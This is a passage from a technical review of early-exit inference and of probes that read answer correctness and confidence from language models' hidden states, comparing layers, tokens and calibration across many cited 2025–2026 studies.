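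Kaplan's tests of confidence scores on the same small model mostly agree with the results from T5. The top probability, the gap between the top two probabilities and the entropy were about equally good at predicting whether a token was acceptable, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.85, compared with 0.59 to 0.75 for a linear classifier on the hidden state. Similarity between neighbouring layers was almost unrelated to acceptability, with correlations between −0.12 and 0.11.

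Shen and Zou do use that similarity to get speedups of 1.53× to 2.16×, but after an "exit" their system still runs compressed 4-bit copies of the remaining layers, which also supply the missing states. The similarity only has to indicate how much error the compression will cause.

Kaplan's system does stop at a middle layer, and its speed gains are smaller. On a laptop, a 7-billion-parameter model ran 1.12 to 1.35 times as fast when 26% to 60% of tokens exited halfway through the layers. The confidence check offsets part of the saving because it adds the equivalent of 2.4 layers in that model and 9.2 in the smallest one.

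### The same confidence means different things on different text

Kaplan also measured how the exit rate depends on what the model is writing. For each kind of text, he looked for the lowest threshold at which 90% of the early tokens were acceptable. These are some of the results for layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Text | Threshold | Tokens that exit |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.30 | 96% |
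| Fact extraction into bullet points | 0.62 | 67% |
| Customer-service replies | 0.70 | 57% |
| Python functions | 0.93 | 29% |
| Explanations in English | 0.89 | 22% |
| The same explanations in Chinese | 0.98 | 8% |

A confidence threshold of 0.70 is safe by this standard for customer-service replies but far too lenient for Chinese. Within each kind of text, higher confidence went with more acceptable tokens, so the scores rank tokens sensibly, but the same score can't be interpreted the same way across different kinds of text.

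The order of the rows reflects how predictable the wording is more than how hard the task is. Worked arithmetic, for example, is full of stock phrases. Consistent with this, Gupta and colleagues found that function words appear in earlier layers than nouns and verbs. There is little evidence about task difficulty itself. *Two-dimensional early exit optimisation of LLM inference* reports large speedups on simpler classification tasks and inconclusive results on its hardest. Wei and colleagues found that the type of task mattered little for Qwen3-8B, but they averaged over all tokens, which can hide a difference confined to a few.

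*FlexEE* (2026) seems to contradict Kaplan. It sets its thresholds using only Wikipedia text, on the grounds that the thresholds follow a very similar trend across layers on other datasets. But it measures this with cosine similarity, which ignores scale. If one dataset needed thresholds half as high as another's at every layer, their cosine similarity would still be 1.

Confidence also means different things at different depths. *SpecBound* (2026) tries to correct for spuriously high confidence in early layers by dividing the scores at layer $\ell$ by a temperature before the softmax:

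$$T_\ell = 1 + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right)$$

In a 32-layer model with $\alpha = 1$, a top token whose score is 3 points above its only rival's has a probability of 0.95 at any layer without the correction. With the correction, its probability is 0.85 at layer 8 and 0.94 at layer 28, so a threshold of 0.9 would allow an exit only at the later layer. The correction delays premature exits, but at a given early layer it lowers the probability of a spurious guess and a real one equally if they have the same lead.

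*Beyond the Final Layer* found the best calibration for languages other than English at middle layers, but it measured the probability that a middle layer gives to the model's final answer. A system only knows that answer after running every layer, so it can't use this measure to decide when to exit early. The best-calibrated layers start at a relative depth of about 0.75, so they don't conflict with Kaplan's poor results for Chinese at half depth.

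### Agreement with the final output is not correctness

The arithmetic problems had the highest exit rate in Kaplan's study, and they are also the only texts in it with answers that one can mark right or wrong. Run in full, three models each solved all 60 problems in a separate test set. With early exit at half depth, they solved far fewer:

| Model | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
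| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 of 60 | 11 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12 of 60 | 34 of 60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28 of 60 | 40 of 60 |

Both thresholds are much stricter than the 0.30 that looked safe for the smallest model. For the 7-billion-parameter model at 0.7, 87% of early tokens were acceptable, the highest rate for any kind of text. But only perhaps five of the roughly 200 tokens in a solution carry the answer, so errors in them hardly affect the average acceptance rate. Several digits may also be plausible under the full model just before a digit is written, and any of them then passes the test. When asked about a car that travels 75 miles on 5 gallons, the model wrote "Miles: 1000" and then began to repeat itself.

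Overconfidence on a few digits may not explain the whole loss. Each wrong token becomes part of the text that the model continues from, and the copied states add further errors. T5 performed well with copied states, but it had been trained to predict from every layer.

Even an exit test that perfectly predicted the full model's output would reproduce its wrong answers. *FlexEE*, for example, sets thresholds so that 99% of exiting tokens match the full model's output. If the full model would name Istanbul as the capital of Turkey, an early exit with "Istanbul" counts as a success. Schuster and colleagues also offer a version that compares the text with reference answers, but it only limits how much worse the early-exit text may be than the full model's, which may itself be wrong.

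Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* that even a well-calibrated estimate of correctness is the wrong score for deciding when to stop. For example, a middle layer might have a 60% chance of being right on each of two questions, with a confidence score that accurately reflects this. The remaining layers would raise that chance to 95% on the first question but leave it at 60% on the second. Only the first question is worth continuing, but the confidence score is the same for both.

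The extreme case is an input that no layer will get right. A calibrated score is low for such an input, so the system runs through every layer when it would be more efficient to stop at once. These inputs can be common. For 25% of the Tiny ImageNet images, none of VGG-16's seven predictions was right. Kubaty and colleagues therefore train an exit score that also takes into account whether later layers would do better, and they report better trade-offs between accuracy and computation than calibration gives. A high score can mean either that the answer is already right or that no layer will get it right, so it can't also serve as a warning of errors. A score that warns of errors has to be trained on answers marked right or wrong.

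## Where in the network probes read correctness best

A correctness probe uses a hidden state to compute a score that predicts whether the model's answer is correct. Researchers usually train one probe for each layer and report which layer works best. In most studies, the probes improve through the early layers and come close to their best performance by the middle of the network or somewhat later. After that, the differences between layers are often so small that the exact position of the peak means little.

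### How a layer sweep works

To sweep the layers of a model, researchers take four steps:

1. Ask the model a few hundred to several thousand questions, and save the hidden state after each layer at a fixed token, such as the last token of the question.
2. Let the model answer, and label each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Train a separate probe for each layer on some of the questions.
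4. Compute each probe's AUROC on the remaining questions and compare the layers.

The usual probe is logistic regression. For layer $\ell$ it estimates

$$P(\text{correct} \mid h_\ell) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_\ell \cdot h_\ell + b_\ell)}}$$

Training finds the weights $w_\ell$ and the constant $b_\ell$ that give the true labels the highest probability. A weighted sum of 0 gives an estimate of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. Hidden states often have more numbers than there are training questions, and a linear probe can then fit even random labels perfectly. To reduce this overfitting, researchers penalise large weights, and many also compress the states before training the probe.

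A simpler probe needs no optimisation. It takes the average state $\mu_1$ of the questions that the model got right and the average state $\mu_0$ of those it got wrong, and scores a new state by how far it lies along the line from one to the other:

$$w = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad s(h) = \frac{\left(h - \frac{\mu_0 + \mu_1}{2}\right) \cdot w}{\|w\|}$$

Suppose each state has two numbers, which average (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. The difference between the averages, $w$, is (2, 0), and their midpoint is (2, 1). A state of (2.5, 4) is classified as right because its first number is 0.5 above the midpoint's. The difference-of-means probe gives the second number no weight because its average is the same in both groups. Logistic regression might still use it, because if random noise pushes both numbers up and down together, subtracting some of the second from the first cancels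 the noise.

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. The models did this reasonably well, but less well on new kinds of task. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers on hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. Orgad and colleagues (2025) found that probes transfer between similar tasks but not between very different ones, and concluded that models encode several notions of truthfulness instead of one.

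### Good by the middle, with exceptions

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) applied the difference-of-means probe to six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They read each model's activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. To choose a layer, they set aside 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and tested every second layer in the smaller models and every fourth in the larger ones. AUROC was low in the early layers, then rose and levelled off around the middle of the network.

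They then trained the probe at the chosen layer on the other TriviaQA questions and tested it on TriviaQA and on other datasets, including the maths word problems in GSM8K. Layer numbers in the table start from 0, as in the paper.

| Model | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth | AUROC on TriviaQA | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 14 | 0.44 | 0.804 | 0.534 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.796 | 0.579 |
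| Ministral 8B | 36 | 18 | 0.50 | 0.734 | 0.578 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64 | 44 | 0.69 | 0.735 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 22 | 0.79 | 0.758 | 0.601 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 76 | 0.95 | 0.826 | 0.499 |

The best layers for probing correctness range from just before the middle of the network to almost the end. This range is compatible with probe performance levelling off halfway through, because the top-scoring layer would then be only slightly better than many others.

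The trivia probe was close to useless on GSM8K. Reading the wrong layer explains little of this, because no model's AUROC exceeded 0.68 even at the best layer for GSM8K. The probe's direction matters more, since a probe trained on GSM8K itself classified 65% to 67% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% for the trivia probe. (These figures presumably weight right and wrong answers equally, since otherwise always predicting "wrong" would have beaten both probes for several models.) The hidden states therefore hold some information about success at maths, but in a different direction from success at trivia.

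The model's activations on a maths question may also contain less information about whether its answer will be correct. A model can recall a fact, or fail to, while it processes the question, but it does most of the work on a word problem later. Llama 3.3 70B solved only 36% of these problems, which suggests that the prompt left it little room to write out its working.

However, a probe can do well on some tasks that need a long answer. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 444 programming tasks, and about 40% of its first attempts passed the unit tests. A logistic probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which attempts would pass with an AUROC of 0.881. Layer 30 of 36 was best more often than any other, but Di Cicco saved only layers 29 to 36, so we don't know whether the signal was just as strong at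 layer 18, halfway through the network.

The widest spread of peaks comes from Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, who tested seven models on 500 TriviaQA questions each. At the last token before the answer, the best layer was at a relative depth of:

- 0.09 in GPT-2 Small and 0.59 in GPT-2 XL
- 0.45 in Pythia-160M, 0 in Pythia-410M, 0.47 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.25 in Pythia-6.9B
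- 0.85 in Qwen2.5-7B

A depth of 0 means the embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token before the first layer. Roy and colleagues warn that this result may come from a fault in how they extracted the states. Most of these signals are too weak to support their suggestion that the best depth varies systematically with a model's size and architecture. For Pythia-160M, the AUROC before the answer was 0.481, so there was no signal to locate. GPT-2 Small got only 66 of its 500 questions right, so its AUROC of 0.619 has a margin of error of about ±0.08, and the best layer could easily change with a different 500 questions.

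Other studies' results differ mainly in the layers after the middle of the network. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested detectors that pool the states of several tokens. On short factual answers, the detectors' scores generally peaked at 40% to 45% of the network's depth and then declined. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trained random forests (collections of decision trees) on the first output token in six models, and the forests' AUROC kept rising with depth.

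*Confidently Wrong* (2026) probed hidden states averaged over all the tokens of answers to financial questions. AUROC was already 0.67 to 0.70 at the embeddings, before the first layer. It rose until about two-thirds of the way through the network, then stayed at 0.76 to 0.79 up to the final layer. An average of embeddings contains only the answer's tokens, so roughly two-thirds of the probe's advantage over guessing came from the answer's wording.

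Di Cicco attributes late declines to the last layers' focus on predicting the next token. If the answer will start with "The" whether it is right or wrong, the final state can predict that token without distinguishing the two cases. But declines are usually small and do not appear everywhere.

### How precisely a sweep can locate the peak

In any one layer sweep, several neighbouring layers usually do about equally well. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, moving two layers away from the chosen one typically lowered the pooling detectors' AUROC by 0.005. In *Confidently Wrong*, AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 0.778 at layer 16 and was still 0.765 at layer 21.

 

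*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fixed its layer in advance, at a relative depth of about 0.44 in three models. A later check of ten depths showed that using the best one would have raised the average AUROC across the three probed properties by less than 0.004.

Studies of Llama 3.1 8B find that probes read correctness best at similar layers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues put the best layer at 14, *Max-pooling Network Revisited* at 12 to 16, and *Confidently Wrong* at 16. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) puts it near 14 on TruthfulQA. The results are similar even though the studies used different questions and read different tokens, so the middle of this model is a reasonable place to look. For Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, one study puts the best layer at 76 and another at 32 to 38. These studies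 read different tokens, which alone can change the best layer, and *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) finds that the dataset also affects it.

Picking the best of many layers also makes a probe look better than it is. Suppose the test set has 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and the probes have learned nothing. Each probe's AUROC will then vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the best of 32 independent probes would score about 0.58 on average. Neighbouring layers have similar states, so their probes make similar errors and the real bias is smaller, but it still inflates the best layer's score. Averaging over several training runs doesn't remove this bias if every run uses the same test questions.

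The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of questions and score it on another. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did this with their 10,000 reserved questions. Di Cicco had only 444 tasks and used nested cross-validation instead:

1. Set aside a random 20% of the tasks.
2. Split the other 80% into five parts, and use them to choose the layer and the strength of the penalty on large weights.
3. Train the chosen probe on the whole 80% and test it once on the 20%.
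4. Repeat with 50 different random splits and average the results.

Across the 50 splits, this procedure chose layer 30 sixteen times, layer 29 thirteen times and layer 33 eight times, and the other five layers shared the remaining thirteen. The model and tasks were the same in every split, so this variation shows that the data provide little evidence about which late layer is best. The choice also hardly affected the score, since the layers' cross-validated AUROCs all lay between 0.873 and 0.878.

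*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) chooses only among layers 10 and above, so it cannot find an earlier peak. It picks the layer with the highest validation score, but only from layers with statistically significant test results, so the choice uses a little information from the test set.

### A claimed peak at 70% of depth

The range of layers tested also matters for a stronger claim about depth. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reported that the best layer was 56% to 70% of the way through the network in all five models they tested, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a question with a candidate answer and read its hidden state at the last token. From 50 labelled questions, they computed the average difference between the state after the right answer and the states after wrong ones. They then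 chose the candidate whose state lay furthest in the direction of that difference.

The experiments covered only seven nominal depths, from 0.60 to 0.90, so they could not have revealed a peak in the first half of the network. The 56% figure comes from a 16-layer model, where a depth of 0.60 rounds to layer 9. That model's results also fit the claim badly. Layer 9 did best on the validation questions, but on the test questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science problems, the method chose the right answer 44.7% of the time at layer 9 and 53.2% at layer 12.

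For two other models, Armstrong and colleagues report different best depths in different tables: 65% and 70% for Qwen-2.5-1.5B, and 70% and 75% for Gemma-2-2B. Accuracy at the two depths differs by at most 1.3 percentage points, so several layers did about equally well for these models too. The study is therefore weak evidence that probes read correctness best at 70% of depth.

### What else a probe could be reading

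A high AUROC on new questions shows that something in the hidden state predicts errors. It doesn't show that the model represents whether it is right. The length of the prompt, for example, predicts success at programming, and a probe could easily pick it up. Di Cicco tested for this by fitting a straight line from prompt length $n$ to each number $h_j$ in the hidden state, and subtracting what the line predicts:

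$$h_j' = h_j - (a_j + b_j n)$$

Removing length in this way lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.881 to 0.842. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, and more flexible models of length did no better, so prompt length does not explain most of the signal. Difficulty still could, because the tasks came in easy, medium and hard tiers, and Di Cicco did not test the probe within a tier.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) controlled coarsely for difficulty. Its questions fell into categories with success rates of 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5%, and it compared the probe with baselines that used features of the prompt, including the category. The probe, which reads the hidden state, was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the strongest baseline. Within two of the categories, the differences were +3.0 and −2.5 points. All three differences are within the noise between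 test folds.

The wording of a question can also be a good predictor of whether a model will answer it correctly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a separate OpenAI model to turn each question's text into a numerical summary, then trained classifiers on these summaries, which contain no information about the tested model's internal state. On TriviaQA, the best of these classifiers beat the hidden-state probe for all six models, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.90. On new questions about which country a city is in or when a famous person was born, the probe's AUROC was 0.06 to 0.22 higher than that of the best baseline in their main comparison. A text classifier can learn which trivia topics are hard for a model, but that helps little once the topics change.

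The probe may transfer partly because it detects the model's tendency to abstain. Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions, and the probe gave these replies its lowest scores. Because the researchers counted such replies as wrong, a probe that detects a coming refusal gets a higher AUROC without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* explains that refusal should be easier to read than correctness because the model itself decides whether to refuse, so its late hidden states must contain that decision. Correctness, however, depends on a fact about the world that the model may not represent.

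Probes may be unreliable on some errors whichever layer they read. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge rather than whether its answer is true. When a false answer draws on real associations with the subject, its hidden states largely overlap with those of correct answers, and standard detectors fail. Answering "Istanbul" for the capital of Turkey would probably be an error of this kind. Made-up answers without such associations form a separate cluster, which a probe can find.

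Then there is the model's own confidence, which costs almost nothing to compute. In the results of Roy and colleagues, the average probability of the answer's tokens predicted errors better than the best probe did in five of seven models. The largest gap was in Pythia-6.9B, at 0.761 to 0.660. The probes' advantage is that they can work before the model has written anything. (Roy and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers by shifting hidden states along the probe's direction, and corrected none. A shift towards "right" may simply not supply a fact that the model lacks.)

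Since a system can use both hidden states and output signals, a fairer test of hidden states is how much they improve on the output signals alone. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) ran this test on a Qwen and a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states to a combination of output signals raised AUROC by 0.029 and 0.060. On a task about whether an identifier exists in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, although hidden states alone did better there than on the multiple-choice questions. The gains were small because the output signals were already close to perfect on that task.

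Liu and colleagues found that middle layers can add useful information to the final layer's. They computed logit-lens measures, such as entropy and the rank of the chosen token, at every layer. A classifier using the measures from all layers before the final one had a higher AUROC than a classifier using only the final layer's. The first classifier also had many times more inputs, so the result doesn't show that any single middle layer outperforms the final layer. The most useful individual measures came from the final layer.

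Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe's score could come from a leak between the training and test questions, or from the luck of picking the best of many layers. The researcher assigns the labels "right" and "wrong" to the questions at random and repeats the whole sweep, including the choice of the best layer. The score should be close to 0.5, and a higher one indicates one of these two problems. Shuffling many times also shows how high a score chance can produce, which gives a threshold that the real probe has to beat. But this test cannot detect a probe that reads prompt length or difficulty, because shuffling also breaks the link between those properties and the labels.

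### Whether ambiguity has a different depth

Correctness probes mostly deal with what a model doesn't know. Ambiguity is a property of the question, so a model might detect it in earlier layers, before recalling any facts. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) provides some support for this idea, though it measures influence on the model's output rather than how well a probe can read ambiguity.

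They started from pairs of sentences such as "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are married to each other", of which only the first is ambiguous. At each layer, they averaged the difference between the hidden states of the two sentences to get an ambiguity direction. They then asked the model whether a sentence was ambiguous, and shifted its state along the direction, first forwards and then backwards. The effect on a sentence $s$ is the change in the model's preference for "Yes" over "No":

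$$\Delta(s) = \psi_{+}(s) - \psi_{-}(s), \qquad \psi(s) = \log P(\text{Yes} \mid s) - \log P(\text{No} \mid s)$$

A layer's selectivity is the average change in preference that the shift causes on ambiguous sentences, minus the average change it causes on clear ones. Selectivity peaked in the early-to-middle layers of all seven models, which had up to 70 billion parameters.

The two kinds of peak measure different things, so they don't establish that models register ambiguity before their own ignorance. A shift at an early layer passes through more of the remaining layers, so selectivity could peak early even if a probe could read ambiguity equally well at every later layer. The prompt also asked explicitly about ambiguity and included worked examples, so the direction may partly encode the coming "Yes" or "No". Nikas and colleagues call their conclusions about how models represent ambiguity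 preliminary, and they did not compare ambiguity with other kinds of uncertainty or with difficulty.

The peaks for correctness are also too broad to compare their depth with that of the peaks for ambiguity. In Llama 3.1 8B, correctness probes do best near the middle, only slightly deeper than an early-to-middle peak for ambiguity. To find out whether the depths differ, researchers would have to train correctness and ambiguity probes on the same questions and read them at the same token in the same model.

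## How the readable layer depends on the token that is read

Identifying a hidden state requires both a layer and a token. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers, produces 6,200 hidden states for a prompt of 100 tokens, and testing every layer at one token covers only 62 of them. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) made an answer unreadable to this model, then repaired one hidden state at a time to see which repairs let the model judge the answer again. Repairs worked best at layer 15 for the last token of the answer, layer 30 for the newline just after it, and layer 35 for the end of the prompt.

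### What a token's state can contain

Suppose a model samples two answers to the question about Turkey's capital, "Ankara" and "Istanbul". The states at the question mark are identical in both runs because they can't depend on later tokens, so a probe there has to give both answers the same score. A probe on the answer's tokens can distinguish them, and the state just after the answer can combine information from the question and the complete answer.

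*Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) compared hidden states from the tokens of the question, the answer and any retrieved passages in Qwen3.5-9B. Most of the usable information about correctness was in the answer's tokens, even when the prompt included passages that could help with the question. However, all the hidden states came from layer 17, so the question's tokens might have been more informative at another layer.

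The prompt can matter more than the token that is read. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) looked for the direction in the hidden state that separates true statements from false ones. This direction barely changed when the prompt ended with a full stop instead of a colon. It did change when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct and ended with the cue "Answer". When the prompt asked the question without that cue, the direction stayed close to the one found with no instruction.

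### How Gemma arrives at a confidence rating

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced a confidence rating through Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt shows a trivia question, the model's earlier answer and a newline, and only then asks for a rating in one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ends with a colon, and the model gives its rating at that token.

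The model might evaluate the answer only at the final colon, or it might already do so at the newline and retrieve the result later. The newline's state can't depend on the request, which comes after it. So if changing that state raises or lowers the rating in a predictable way, the model must have evaluated the answer before anyone asked. (The prompt does begin by announcing a question and an earlier answer, which may hint at what is coming.)

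Five kinds of intervention gave similar results. The table shows the layers at which each had its strongest effect:

| Intervention | Newline after the answer | Final colon |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 21–25 | 30–35 |
| Patching | 25 | rises sharply after 30 |
| Ablation | 25 | rises after 30 |
| Swapping | 26 | later than at the newline |
| Blocking attention | 22–28 (to the answer) | 30–36 (to the newline) |

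Layer 25 has a relative depth of 0.40, and layers 30 to 35 have relative depths of 0.48 to 0.56. Layer 25 may therefore be a good place for a monitor to read this model's confidence from the newline, but too early to read it from the final colon.

Steering tests whether the model uses the information a probe can read. The researchers took the average state over 25 high-confidence answers, subtracted the average over 25 low-confidence ones, and added a small multiple of the difference to the state during new questions. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference should represent confidence rather than correctness. Adding it at the newline raised the rating, and subtracting it there lowered it. Neither had any effect at the next token.

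Patching tests whether one state is enough to restore the rating. The researchers replaced the answer's token embeddings with averages, which reduced confident ratings to the lowest class. Restoring the newline's original state at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's state recovered none (−1.4%). Restoring the final colon's state in the late layers recovered almost all of it, as expected, because the model computes the rating directly from that token's last state.

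Ablation tests whether the model needs the newline's state to produce a rating. Replacing that state with an average over confident and unconfident cases only partly disrupted the ratings, so the model has other ways to produce them.

The researchers inserted the newline's state from one question into another to test whether these results arose only because the state describes what the answer says, or because disturbing it confuses the model in some general way. A confident case's rating fell more when the inserted state came from an unconfident case than when it came from another confident one. Both swaps bring in a state from a different question and answer, so only the difference in confidence can explain the gap.

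Attention blocking shows where the information travels. With a short prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9, blocking attention from the newline to the answer changed about 20% of the ratings. Blocking attention from the final colon to the newline changed about 21%, at later layers. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed only about 10%, no more than a control did. The colon therefore seems to retrieve an evaluation that already exists. Each test blocked 12 neighbouring layers at once, so the results are better evidence for the order of the two steps than for the exact layers where they occur.

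With the full prompt, cutting the final colon off from the newline had no effect, probably because the information can pass through the hundred-plus tokens between them. The researchers then cut every later token off from the last token of the answer, which changed 50% of the ratings. When they let only the newline keep its access to that token, 20% changed. Much of the information can therefore pass through the newline, but not necessarily all of it.

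Probes alone could not have found this route, because they also predicted the rating from tokens where steering and patching had no effect, such as the one after the newline. The newline also played a special role in Qwen 2.5 7B, and with maths and multiple-choice questions. In a model that reasons at length before it answers, patching and swapping at the newline still had an effect but ablation did not, perhaps because the reasoning text carries the same information.

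### More than the answer's probabilities

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the ratings reflect only how probable the answer's tokens were when the model wrote them. They summarised those probabilities in six ways, such as their average logarithm and the lowest value. Together, the six measures explained 10% of the variance in the ratings, and the newline's state at layer 40 explained another 38%.

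The token just before the answer provides a second test, since its last state produces the answer's first token. Probes at this token explained only about 20% of the variance in the ratings, compared with about 75% at the newline. The 75% figure is higher than the 48% implied by the first analysis, possibly because the two analyses penalised large weights differently. Steering, patching and ablation at the token before the answer did not affect the rating.

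The additional information did not make the ratings more accurate. They predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for the answer's average log-probability. Some of what the newline adds may therefore be only weakly related to whether the answer is right.

### One judgement, three tokens

The error-detection study gives the clearest comparison of tokens within one task. Gemma saw its own answer to a trivia question and had to say whether it was correct. Kumaran and colleagues measured its success with d′, which is 0 when a model approves right and wrong answers equally often. Approving 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones would give a d′ of 1. Replacing the answer's embeddings with averages lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. The researchers then restored one state at a time:

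| Restored token | Best layer | Relative depth | d′ after restoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 15 | 0.24 | 1.23 |
| Newline after the answer | 30 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 0.56 | 1.25 |

Restoring the model's state at the last token of the answer also restores the answer itself, which the remaining 47 or so layers can evaluate again. The early peak at that token therefore doesn't mean that the model has finished evaluating the answer by layer 15. The newline is not part of the answer, so it shows the evaluation more clearly.

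Ablating the newline alone had no effect at any layer. At layer 27, ablating the answer's last token left d′ at 0.82, and ablating both lowered it to 0.31. The two tokens therefore seem to hold overlapping copies of the evaluation.

### Readable confidence, barely readable correctness

Gemma's internal confidence is also readable before it answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave it hard factual questions with four options and probed the last token before the answer for two kinds of confidence. Stated confidence is a rating the model gives in a separate run after seeing its answer. Calibrated confidence is the probability of the chosen option after all the scores are divided by a constant, set on other questions to minimise calibration error.

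They scored these probes with $R^2$, the share of variance explained. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and it can be negative on new data. At layer 37 (relative depth 0.60), $R^2$ was 0.39 for stated confidence and 0.58 for calibrated confidence. The main text calls both values peaks, but in the supplement, $R^2$ for calibrated confidence keeps rising, reaching 0.74 at the last layer, which produces the probabilities. For stated confidence, $R^2$ declines after layers 37 to 40. So even at a single token, the best layer depends on which kind of confidence is being read.

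Correctness was much harder to read at the same token. The best probe, at layer 50, had an AUROC of only 0.59. If right and wrong answers were equally common and their scores followed bell curves of equal width, that would correspond to an $R^2$ of about 0.03. Calibrated confidence predicted correctness only slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.62. A monitor could therefore estimate Gemma's confidence well and still predict poorly whether its answer is right.

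In the four-option test, probes could not predict either kind of confidence at any layer from the last token of the question, which comes before the options. Confidence in this test depends partly on which alternatives the model has to reject, and the model has not processed them at that point. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues could predict correctness from the last token of a trivia question, but their questions had no answer options.

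Gemma's confidence also affects whether it answers. When the prompt offered a fifth option to abstain, steering the last token towards low confidence led the model to abstain on an average of 66.5% of the questions across layers 30 to 40, and steering it towards high confidence reduced this to 7.0%. The effect was strongest at layer 31, six layers before the probes' reported peak, although the probes used the prompt without the fifth option. Accuracy on the questions the model answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%. After the researchers accounted for both kinds of confidence, the correctness probe no longer helped predict when the model would abstain.

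The same gap appears after the answer. In the error-detection study, a probe on the newline at layer 30 predicted Gemma's verdict on its own answer with an AUROC of 0.986. But Gemma judged 68% of its wrong answers correct, so a monitor that relied on this verdict would miss most errors even if it predicted the verdict perfectly.

A probe trained on correctness labels may pick up the model's self-assessment, because correctness and self-assessment usually agree. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated the two by using wrong answers that a model confidently endorses and right answers that it confidently rejects. At the last token of the answer, directions derived from correctness labels often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones.

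Lu then estimated one direction for self-assessment and another for correctness, and tested whether each carried over between maths and film trivia. In the middle-to-late layers (relative depths of 0.4 to 0.8), the self-assessment direction carried over in all four models. The correctness direction scored below chance in every case. Success on a new subject is therefore weak evidence that a probe reads correctness. Because these were selected conflicts, the results don't show how often a probe would fail in ordinary use.

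### Before and after the answer

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared states from before and after the answer in five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Kale prompted each model three times, first to estimate its chance of solving a problem, then to solve it, and then to estimate the chance that its answer was right. Kale trained linear probes to predict correctness from the last token of the first and third prompts. Both prompts also contain a request for a confidence estimate, so these tokens are not the last tokens of the question and the answer.

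The table shows the calibration error before and after the answer, averaged over the paper's individual model results. One model has no value at layer 32.

| Layer | Factual questions | Logic | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.22 → 0.15 | 0.25 → 0.19 | 0.43 → 0.34 |
| 16 | 0.16 → 0.11 | 0.20 → 0.17 | 0.34 → 0.23 |
| 24 | 0.19 → 0.13 | 0.25 → 0.21 | 0.37 → 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.27 → 0.26 | 0.41 → 0.25 |

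On average, states read after the answer were better calibrated than states read before it at every layer. For individual models, this held in 50 of 57 comparisons, and all five clear exceptions were on logic problems. Kale places the best layers at around 16 to 24, and in these averages layer 16 is best in every column, both before and after the answer.

This doesn't contradict the shifts in Gemma. A shift of ten layers out of 62 would be about five layers in a 32-layer model, which is less than the eight-layer gap between probes. Both readings also came from the end of a confidence prompt, so the two tokens had similar roles. The averages are weak evidence about relative depth, because layer 16 is halfway through Llama-3.1-8B but only a quarter of the way through the 64-layer Qwen3-32B. The sweep did not cover the second half of Qwen3-32B.

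Reading a state after the answer requires the model to write the answer first, which makes the estimate 2.2 to 2.5 times as expensive. Kale therefore trained a predictor that uses only the earlier state but imitates the later probe:

1. Train a probe on states after the answer to predict correctness, and record its estimate $t_i$ for each training question.
2. Fit a linear predictor $\hat{c}_i$ on the states before the answer to minimise $\sum_i (\hat{c}_i - t_i)^2$.
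3. On new questions, run only the second predictor.

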